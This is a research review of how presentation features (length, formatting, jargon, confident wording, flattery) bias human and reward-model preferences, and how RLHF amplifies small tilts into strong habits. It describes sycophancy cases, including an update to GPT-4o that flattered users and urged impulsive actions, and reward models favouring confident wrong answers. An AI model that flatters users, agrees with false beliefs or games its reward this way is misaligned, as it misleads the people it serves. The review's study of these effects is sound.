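Several of the strongest features concern the substance of answers. On Arena, the dislike of refusals came largely from conversations in which one model refused a sexual or otherwise harmful request and the other complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes where this pattern was strongest and trained a new reward model. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. The penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment can be explained by some people asking for outfit ideas or help with a website and getting a lecture about the environment.

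#### Differences between voters

An average can also hide disagreement within a dataset. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the people who rated answers for Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists, contrary to the majority's strong preference for lists. Correcting everyone's votes by the same amount would treat these people as if they liked lists too.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, make the stronger claim that Arena's overall ranking fails to capture most people's preferences. They ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active users and compared these rankings with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote, and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. But the average user in the study had asked only 59 questions, and 20 models form 190 possible pairs. Rankings from so few votes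 would differ a lot by chance even if everyone had the same taste, so the correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence of how much people really disagree.

#### A dataset where length and tone hardly matter

Not every dataset shows a large association between presentation and preference. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, whose training set has 160,800 pairs. The preferred texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Being preferred had a correlation of only 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with the number of polite expressions.

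The strength of the preference behind a 16-character gap depends on how much the answers in a pair differ in length. If the difference is typically 100 characters, a 16-character gap means the longer answer wins 58% of the time, since 0.58 × 100 − 0.42 × 100 = 16. If the difference is typically 1,000 characters, the longer answer wins only 50.8% of the time. Oprea and Bâra found that most pairs were close in length, which limits how large the gap can be, so the 16 characters could reflect a moderate preference for longer answers.

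The texts in this dataset also contain the earlier conversation, which is the same in both versions. If the measurements of sentiment and politeness included that conversation, they would make the two answers look more alike than they were. Even so, Movva and colleagues' results also suggest that simple features matter less in this dataset. Their features captured 93% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing on Arena, but 30% on HH-RLHF.

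### What the regressions leave out

Style control solves part of the d + r problem. If better models generally write longer answers, the regression can attribute their advantage to the models' scores. It can still go wrong when a model's longer answers are better than its shorter ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct.

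Suppose Wordy won 56% of the time on those 800 questions because it worked through each problem while Terse gave only a conclusion, and the voters did not care about length at all. The votes and the regression result would be the same as before. Style control would again put the models level, but this time it would have removed an advantage that Wordy deserved. A model's fall after style control therefore doesn't prove that voters had overrated it.

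Unmeasured features cause the opposite error. A model may win votes because its answers sound confident, and a regression that counts only tokens, headers, bold passages and lists will attribute most of those wins to substance. If confident answers also tend to be longer, the length coefficient may include some of the effect.

In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) say that confident answers probably sway voters in the French government's arena, which had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. They also expect voters to favour longer answers, emojis and a conversational style even when the information is about equally good. Some people may vote without reading both answers carefully. Contrary to Scale AI's finding, they suspect that slow answers put people off. They did not measure these biases, and they consider the influence of style hard to separate from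 what people really want.

Movva and colleagues' method can find features that nobody had thought to count, but it cannot show that those features caused the choices. For example, the 14-point penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF covers both answers that hedge and answers that avoid the question. Someone who rejects an evasive answer may want the missing information. To find out whether hedging itself loses votes, researchers would have to show people the same information worded cautiously and worded confidently. In 2024, Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials of this kind for length and formatting.

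## Experiments that restyle AI answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran something close to such a trial. They took short questions from Arena, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them, and made pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list structure or jargon. To test agreement with the user, they instead generated questions that already contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. To test vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing, where a good answer has to be specific.

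### Rewriting an answer twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos in nearly everything it rewrites. If it turns a paragraph with typos into a list and people prefer the list, they may only be responding to the better spelling.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way around this, which Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted. The model rewrites the original answer to add the feature, then rewrites that version to remove the feature. The researchers compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. In an invented example, a list adds 0.5 points to an answer's score, and correct spelling adds 1 point.

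| Version | List | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Yes | 4 |
| First rewrite | Yes | No | 5.5 |
| Second rewrite | No | No | 5 |

Comparing the first rewrite with the original puts the effect of the list at 1.5 points, three times its true size. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.5 points, because neither has the original's typos.

Reber and colleagues prove that this gives the right average if the side effects of rewriting are the same whether the model adds or removes the feature, and if they change the score by the same amount either way. The proof covers only reward models, but removing differences in spelling should also help when people choose between answers.

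Changing an answer's length probably violates the first assumption. Bharadwaj and colleagues told the model to change nothing else, but longer rewrites tend to add claims and shorter ones tend to lose them. Because these side effects are opposite, a second rewrite cannot cancel them. The vagueness instruction explicitly tells the model to change the content by covering more topics with less detail on each.

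### What people chose

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. For four of the features, the judges were online workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a screening test for AI tasks. They could declare a tie and had to justify each choice in writing. The vagueness questions required technical knowledge, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

The table leaves out pairs without a majority. The last column follows from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

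| Feature added | Pairs with a majority | Majority preferred the version with more of it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 95 | About 89% | 40 pairs |
| Agreement with the user | 85 | About 50% | 19 pairs |
| Length | 89 | 34% | 14 pairs |
| Jargon | 91 | 21% | 29 pairs |
| Vagueness | 98 | Less than half | 56 pairs |

People judging AI answers liked lists, disliked jargon and usually preferred the shorter answer, whereas contest raters had given padded ideas slightly higher marks for creativity. But the people judging AI answers often disagreed about length. All three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs, fewer than the 22 or so expected by chance. The majority vote on any single length pair therefore means little, but the shorter version won 59 pairs to 30 overall, which is unlikely to be an accident.

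This result is surprising because longer answers tend to win on Arena, where the questions came from. If extra content explains those wins, much of the length coefficient in style control reflects r, the link between length and quality, rather than d, the effect of length itself. The raters may also have been more careful than Arena's visitors, since they were paid and had to explain their choices.

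### How models judged the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three general-purpose models acting as judges. They used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the human majority

A model that always chose the shorter answer would have a length skew of 0% but a miscalibration of 34%, because people preferred the longer answer 34% of the time.

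Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. But human choices were so mixed that, for the four features judged by online workers, even a model that always followed people's usual preference would have disagreed with the majority in about 29% of cases.

The reward models preferred the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 21% for people. They also chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

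List structure was the exception. The reward models chose the structured answer about as often as people did and disagreed with the majority in only about 13% of those pairs. They favored answers that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did. The general-purpose judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, preferred the more agreeable answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

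### Why the training data look different

Bharadwaj and colleagues suspected that the reward models had learned these habits from their training data, a public collection called Skywork. They examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time.

The result for structure is consistent with the experiment, because the average correlation of −0.12 covers all five features and people can like lists while disliking most of the others. Jargon is harder to reconcile, because people rejected it in the rewritten pairs but it had a slight advantage in the training data.

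One explanation is that a model that can answer a technical question well is more likely to use the correct terms, so jargon can accompany better answers even if readers dislike it. In the terms used for proposals, d is negative but d + r is positive. The questions also differ. The experiment used general questions from Arena, while about half of the largest part of Skywork is mathematics and another 14% is programming, where technical terms may be necessary.

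The training data also reflect people's preferences much less than they seem to. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferred answers as chosen by humans, but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that another reward model, ArmoRM, labelled about 73% of the pairs and GPT-4 about 10%. People labelled the remaining 17%, but roughly half of those pairs concern safety, where a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences by always ranking refusal of a harmful request above compliance. Only about 9% of the pairs reflect people's ratings of how helpful an answer was.

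Bharadwaj and colleagues used a revised version of the collection, which probably has a similar mix. The 65.5% is therefore mostly evidence of what ArmoRM scores highly. It can still help explain why models trained on the collection favour lists, but the 95 rewritten pairs are better evidence that people favour them.

### Errors in well-written answers

Even if people dislike padding, they might still overlook a false claim in a fluent answer. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether factual errors lower an answer's ratings more than brevity or bad English does. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways, and edited the answers by hand when the model left out the intended flaws. For a question about stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented combination of flute-playing and yoga.

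A crowd of 377 online workers compared the answers in pairs. Another 20 people, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. Wu and Aji call these 20 people experts, but they did not specialize in the questions' topics.

Wu and Aji report Elo ratings. The table shows these as the chance that a correct, well-written answer of about 100 words would beat each flawed one, with a tie counting as half a win.

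| Flaw | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct but half as long | 67% | 68% |

The crowd rated a correct answer lower when it was cut to half its length than when it was filled with major errors. They also penalised poor grammar slightly more than major errors, though an answer with major errors would beat an ungrammatical one only about 51% of the time. The experts penalised major errors more than any other flaw, but they still rated a full-length answer with several minor errors about as highly as a correct short one.

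Length affected content as well as presentation here, because a 50-word answer has room for less advice. The crowd's weak reaction to errors is more worrying. When Wu and Aji asked the crowd to judge accuracy separately, it rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. The workers apparently missed the errors or did not check for them, rather than noticing them and forgiving them because the answer was pleasant to read.

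Some workers may have paid little attention and chosen at random. That would pull every figure in the crowd's column towards 50%, but it would not by itself make brevity look worse than major errors. The experts' figures are uncertain because their 200 comparisons were spread over twelve versions, so each version appeared only about 33 times. That is enough to show that the experts disliked major errors, but not whether they minded spelling errors more than grammar errors.

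### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's style could hide its errors. They knew of no earlier research on this question in language model evaluation. They first asked online workers to rate ordinary answers for overall quality and had other workers mark specific faults. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

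The researchers then instructed several models to answer assertively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. One group of workers marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true number. The workers missed factual errors overall, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without a style instruction, although the researchers had found fewer. Cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

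Complex language did not have the same effect. The workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in others, though the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. Complex language may impress readers in other ways, but this experiment gives no sign that it hides mistakes.

More assertive answers also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. However, the models wrote a new answer for each style instead of rewording an existing one, so the content changed as well. When asked how to make sloe gin and instructed to be cautious, one model wrote that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin. A reader has good reason to rate that answer lower. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, although Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared errors.

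A later experiment separated confidence from the answer more cleanly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people questions with a model's answers and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They kept the answer to each question the same but varied whether the model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none.

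People believed an answer more with each step up in its stated confidence. They also believed it more when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them recognise errors. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they rated the correct one as more likely to be right 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% could be due to chance.

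These results support Hosking and colleagues' finding about assertiveness, with much less change in content. The content still differed somewhat, because some of the unsure explanations included reasons for doubt. People were also estimating correctness rather than choosing the answer they preferred, though raters will presumably tend to choose the answer they think is more likely to be right.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the stated confidence matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer. In such cases, stated confidence is evidence about whether an answer is correct, so a preference for confident answers does not contaminate the feedback.

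*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a very small experiment in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations add substance as well as words, so the experiment does not test presentation alone. Still, it suggests that people can feel much better informed after reading something that barely helped them.

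Whether raters reward certainty itself is less clear. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in existing preference data. Human raters tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, but emphatic expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. A model may therefore gain votes by leaving out "I'm not sure" but gain no more by adding "definitely". Because this data did not come from a controlled experiment, raters may have rejected the hedged answers partly because they were worse in other ways.

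### Warmth and flattery

Flattery is hard to study as presentation alone, because agreeing with someone usually changes what an answer claims. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute posted on Reddit, where other users had blamed the poster. Each participant read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the other users. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unacceptable.

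In both experiments, people rated the quality of supportive replies 9% higher than that of critical ones. But the two gave opposite verdicts, so most of this difference may come from what the replies said rather than how they said it. The second experiment also had no neutral model for comparison, so its result may reflect people's dislike of being condemned more than their enjoyment of being supported. Participants called the supportive model objective or fair about as often as the critical one, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

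The first experiment also tested warmth separately. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly version did not change people's views about who was in the right. It seems to have made a critical model appear more moral, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7, but not a supportive one. Cheng and colleagues do not report any effect of warmth on quality ratings.

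In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one version to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, and gave the default version no extra instructions. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default.

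Neither agreeable version scored clearly higher than the default. Naveed and Fain suggest that the default was already so agreeable that more flattery added little. On one test, the default matched the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, while a neutral model would match it 50% of the time. They also note that their instructions changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner, its disagreement or both.

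Too much flattery may lower people's ratings of a reply. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people read replies about personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Their ratings rose from critical to neutral or affirming replies, then fell for openly flattering ones. People did not find the most flattering replies the warmest.

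Yet many people choose a flattering assistant when they can compare it with others. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the flattering one. Those who picked it were more likely than other participants to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Someone who wanted company might therefore be more likely to stand by that choice than someone who wanted advice.

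Bharadwaj and colleagues may have found no preference for agreement because their raters were reading replies to somebody else's opinion. A rater who loves modern art has no reason to enjoy a reply agreeing that it is lazy. The researchers also instructed the model not to overdo the agreement when rewriting replies. Flattery could matter more when raters write their own questions, as they do on Arena.

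### How much the samples can show

When content was held roughly constant, lists made people more likely to choose an answer, and jargon made them less likely. Confident wording made people more likely to believe an answer. Warmth had modest effects on trust, and mild agreement had no detectable effect on choices.

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made an answer more believable, while raters in the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues usually preferred the shorter version. People may take a long explanation as a sign that the answer is right and still find it tedious to read. The added text also differed between the experiments. Steyvers and colleagues compared explanations of about 24 to 34 words with ones of about 64 to 115 words, and the extra words could supply reasons. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from full answers and asked for longer versions with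 no new content.

The experiments that directly tested which answers people choose were small. Allowing for chance, the 89% preference for lists could be about 82 to 94%, the 21% for jargon 14 to 30%, and the 34% for longer answers 25 to 44%. People's dislike of padding may therefore be strong or slight. These ranges assume that the 100 questions are typical of what people ask. GPT-4o wrote every pair, and people might react differently to the prose of current models.

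The even split on agreement with the user is the least informative result, because it is consistent with a true preference anywhere from about 40 to 60%. Bharadwaj and colleagues had 85 pairs and would have needed nearly 800 to have a good chance of detecting a 55% preference.

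## How training enlarges small tilts in human ratings

RLHF trains a model to write answers that score highly. If people prefer the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, the longer one has the higher score every time, and a model trained hard enough to raise its score will almost always write it. The preference would hardly matter if the model just reproduced it by writing the longer answer 55% of the time.

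### From a 55% preference to a 98% habit

The last step of RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − beta × average of ln(trained probability / starting probability)

Both averages cover the answers the model writes during training. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and beta sets its weight. The larger beta is, the closer the model stays to where it started, even when moving further would increase the reward.

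At the optimum, reward − beta × ln(trained probability / starting probability) has the same value for every answer to a question. If one answer had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the total. Rearranging gives a simple rule:

trained probability is proportional to starting probability × exp(reward / beta).

Suppose a model has two equally good answers to a question, one longer than the other, and at first gives each half the time. If 55% of people prefer the longer answer, the Bradley-Terry formula puts its reward 0.2 points higher, because sigmoid(0.2) = 0.55. With beta = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.2 / 0.05) = exp(4), or about 55. The model then gives the longer answer 98% of the time.

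The table shows how often the trained model gives the longer answer for other values of beta, and for a model that started by giving it only 10% of the time.

| Beta | Training multiplies the odds by | Longer answer, from a 50% start | Longer answer, from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

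The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the two answers are equally good. If the shorter answer were instead better by 0.3 points, it would still lead by 0.1 after the longer one's bonus of 0.2. Only 52% of raters would choose it, but the trained model would give it 88% of the time. Training therefore also enlarges small preferences for better answers, which is part of why RLHF works. A slight preference for length decides the outcome mainly when the answers differ little in other ways, and there are usually many equally good ways to word an answer.

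Beta's effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving beta, so a beta of 0.05 can mean strong pressure in one project and moderate pressure in another.

Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the model that earns the most reward always gives the majority's answer, even when preferences split 51% to 49%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use this example in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call the loss of minority preferences "preference collapse". It can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better reward models would not prevent it. Developers can stop training early, but Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't entirely remove the bias, because training still moves the model toward a skewed target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning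 is Designed to Mode Collapse* similarly finds that, at the weak penalties developers commonly use, the target tends to concentrate on a narrow range of answers.

The starting probabilities can make this worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that raters tend to favour text to which an untuned language model already assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. In the formula, a conventional answer then has both a higher starting probability and a higher reward. If it starts at 70% with the same reward lead of 0.2, it ends at over 99%.

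### Which habits grow

A real model chooses among far more than two answers, and their scores vary. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes a habit more common in this setting. Their main example is sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief.

Under weak pressure, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can matter more than the average. In an invented example, every correcting answer scores 0, while 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 and the other 1% score 0.5, so agreeing answers score lower on average. Under weak pressure (beta = 1), a model that started by agreeing half the time would agree slightly less, about 48% of the time. Under strong pressure (beta = 0.05), it would agree more than 99% of the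 time, nearly always in the style of the rare high-scoring answers. Training can therefore make a model agree more even when the reward model correctly favors correcting answers on average.

Shapira and colleagues also analyse a simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose a model's answers are all equally good, half of them are long, and the reward model gives long ones a tiny bonus. The selected answer is long 75% of the time when N is two and 94% of the time when N is four, because a short answer is selected only if every answer is short. The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, but it would if the answers also varied in quality.

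To test their predictions, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the rest it made sycophancy rarer.

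That means the reward models favoured correction on most questions, so RLHF doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic overall. But in this test, a model trained with RLHF was more sycophantic than the version it started from. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may favour answers that match their own mistakes.

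### Training experiments

Length was the first such habit that researchers studied closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models that were small for the time on three sets of preferences. In one set, human ratings of answers to open-ended questions, raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. That figure and the beta of 0.04 are both close to those in the invented example. After RLHF, the average answer was 230 tokens long, up from 100.

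When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained in one of their three datasets. It was 53% in the dataset of votes from a technical question site and 27% in the dataset of artificial preferences.

Much of the distortion arose before the language model was trained. The reward model for the human ratings predicted the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time, but its scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. It learned little from most pairs, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. In the 98% example, the reward model copies the raters' preference without exaggerating it, so the example leaves out this distortion.

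Singhal and colleagues also tripled beta to 0.12. Average length then reached only 120 tokens in the first dataset, consistent with the formula, but hardly changed in the other two. Some of the added length may have been useful. A model rewarded only for approaching a target length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, close to the 58% for the model trained with the learned reward model. However, AI models judged these comparisons and may themselves have been biased toward longer answers.

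#### A few hundred pairs

Reward models can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer containing a list from a training set, then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, always marking the one with the list as better. They did the same with bold type. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version of an answer.

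| Share of added pairs | Prefers lists | Prefers bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

Even the 0.70% amounted to at most about 500 pairs. Unlike a 55% preference, this small tilt came from a few pairs that were completely one-sided. The answers in each pair differed only in formatting, so that was all a reward model could learn from them, and the rest of the data contained no lists or bold type to offset the effect. In ordinary preference data, where both good and bad answers contain lists, the same few pairs would probably have less influence.

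Zhang and colleagues then used a reward model with both biases to train language models. Formatting increased most when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. After one round with 20,000 questions, a model trained this way used about as much formatting as one trained on 60,000 questions whose answers the researchers had generated and scored only once, at the start. They explain that adding a list is easier than improving an answer's content. Real training stops before the optimum, so the easiest ways to gain reward may dominate first.

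#### The same tilt with different results

Neither experiment fully separates the raters' taste from real differences in quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, separated the two by ending each answer with an invented signature. They simulated 60 raters, most of whom favoured first names associated with women and with Black people. If two answers were otherwise equal, an average rater would choose the one with the favoured kind of name about 73% of the time.

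They trained two models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as RLHF but learns from the recorded choices without a separate reward model. Before training, both models used each kind of name about half the time. Afterwards, they used the favoured kinds 96 to 99% of the time. The raters were simulated, but a name in a signature has no bearing on an answer's quality, so this is clear evidence that training can enlarge a pure presentation effect.

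Ferrara and colleagues repeated the training with the choices of 227 real people. Those people chose the longer answer about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. When only one answer had Markdown formatting, such as headings or lists, they chose it about equally often.

| Feature of the model's answers | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 289 → 385 | 310 → 378 |
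| Share with Markdown, adjusted for length | 58% → 62% | 56% → 57% |

Answers became much longer, but the small changes in formatting could be due to chance. The models had still learned the raters' taste for formatting. Their implicit scores, which Ferrara and colleagues calculated from the change in each answer's probability, predicted people's choices better when only one answer was formatted. Perhaps formatting changed less because a model can lengthen almost any answer, but many answers have nothing worth putting in a list. Developers can't predict from the size of a tilt in the ratings alone how much a model will change.

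#### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about these problems for years, yet many remain. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led a major benchmark. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones favoured short answers so strongly that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

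All five models ranked the same wrong answers higher when the answers sounded certain than when they included an admission of doubt. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". When a model had ranked the correct answer first, a user's wrong suggestion changed its choice to the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model.

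Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these rewards, so their results do not show how much of each bias would reach users. Most of their questions also had answers that a program could check, so developers have less need for a learned reward model on such questions. Other researchers have found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

### Cases in released models

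On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift.

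The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgment. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it mainly for that reason. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already acknowledged that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

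This is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to bad behavior in a widely used model, but it is not a clean test. OpenAI made several changes in the same update and has not published how much each contributed. Much of the problem was also the substance of the replies, since encouraging someone to act on impulse is bad advice in any tone.

Leaderboard votes can reward a similar kind of tuning. Also in April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the Arena leaderboard. This version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one developers could download. This was the version that fell when Arena's researchers accounted for tone and emojis, so its manner may have won it votes. But we can't tell from the votes how Meta trained it, or whether RLHF had turned a slight preference among voters into a strong habit in the model.

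OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

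OpenAI used a separate reward to encourage the Nerdy style. Its researchers found that in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problems. The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but as creature words became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The company then reused some of the model's answers as training examples, which could strengthen the habit further. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

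OpenAI does not say whether that reward was based on human ratings, so the goblins are not evidence of a bias in raters. But they do show that a habit that training rewards in one setting can spread to others, and can carry over into later models through their training data. The formula for a single question leaves out both effects.

### How people who write proposals learn

People who write crowdfunding pitches and grant applications also learn what sells, but much more slowly. A Kickstarter creator gets one result after weeks of campaigning and cannot tell which phrases helped. Creators may also draw different lessons from their campaigns, so a mistaken belief about what backers like need not spread to everyone. The gradual spread of promotional adjectives through NIH project summaries may be an example of such learning.

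A language model, by contrast, can write thousands of answers and get a score for each before the company releases it. What it learns then affects its conversations with all its users at once.

Slow learning also gives the audience time to react. Employers on Freelancer.com partly adjusted once AI tools made tailored proposals easy to write. Backers could tire of a phrase that every campaign uses. A reward model, by contrast, will keep giving the same bonus for length until its developers correct it or train it on new ratings.

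## Which effects carry over from proposals to AI answers

Training can turn raters' slight preference into a strong habit in the model, so it matters which of the effects found with proposals also occur when people rate AI answers. A person who compares two unlabelled answers never sees some of the things that sway backers and grant reviewers. Five tests help to identify which effects carry over.

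1. Can the rater see the cue? A voter who doesn't know which company made a model can't favour it for its name.
2. Does the cue differ between the answers compared? Only the difference between two scores matters in the Bradley-Terry formula, so if both answers open with the same compliment, its effect cancels out.
3. Is the substance hard to check? Suppose a cue is worth half a point. If two answers seem equally good, the one with the cue wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. If the rater can see that it is also better by three points, the cue only raises its chance from 95% to 97%.
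4. Is there direct evidence from AI ratings? Studies of backers can suggest what to look for, but raters may react differently.
5. Can training exploit the cue? A model can add a heading to almost any answer, but it can mention survival rates only when someone asks about a subject like surgery.

Even a cue that strongly affects backers can't bias raters' choices if they can't see it or if it is the same in every answer. The other tests help us judge how much harm a cue could do and how sure we can be about it.

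| Effect | Can raters see it? | Does it differ between answers? | Is the substance hard to check? | Evidence from AI ratings | Can training exploit it? | Contamination | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | Usually | Often | Longer answers win votes, but padding lost in an experiment | Easily | Plausible when answers differ in content | Moderate but mixed |
| Formatting | Yes | Often | Sometimes | People usually chose lists over paragraphs | Easily | Partial, since many readers want it | Strong for the effect, weak for contamination |
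| Promotional or positive tone | Yes | Often | Often | Cheerful answers win votes, but warmth alone had modest effects | Easily | Possible | Weak |
| Confidence | Yes | Often | Yes | Confident wording makes answers more believable | Easily | Likely | Moderate |
| Jargon | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, for laypeople | People usually rejected it | Yes, because reward models like it | Unlikely to come from raters | Moderate |
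| Flattery | Often without noticing | Sometimes | Yes, in personal matters | Replies that side with the user get higher ratings | Easily | Plausible when users rate replies to themselves | Moderate |
| Gain or loss framing | Yes | Rarely | Not if the figures are given | None found | Only on some topics | Probably slight | Very weak |
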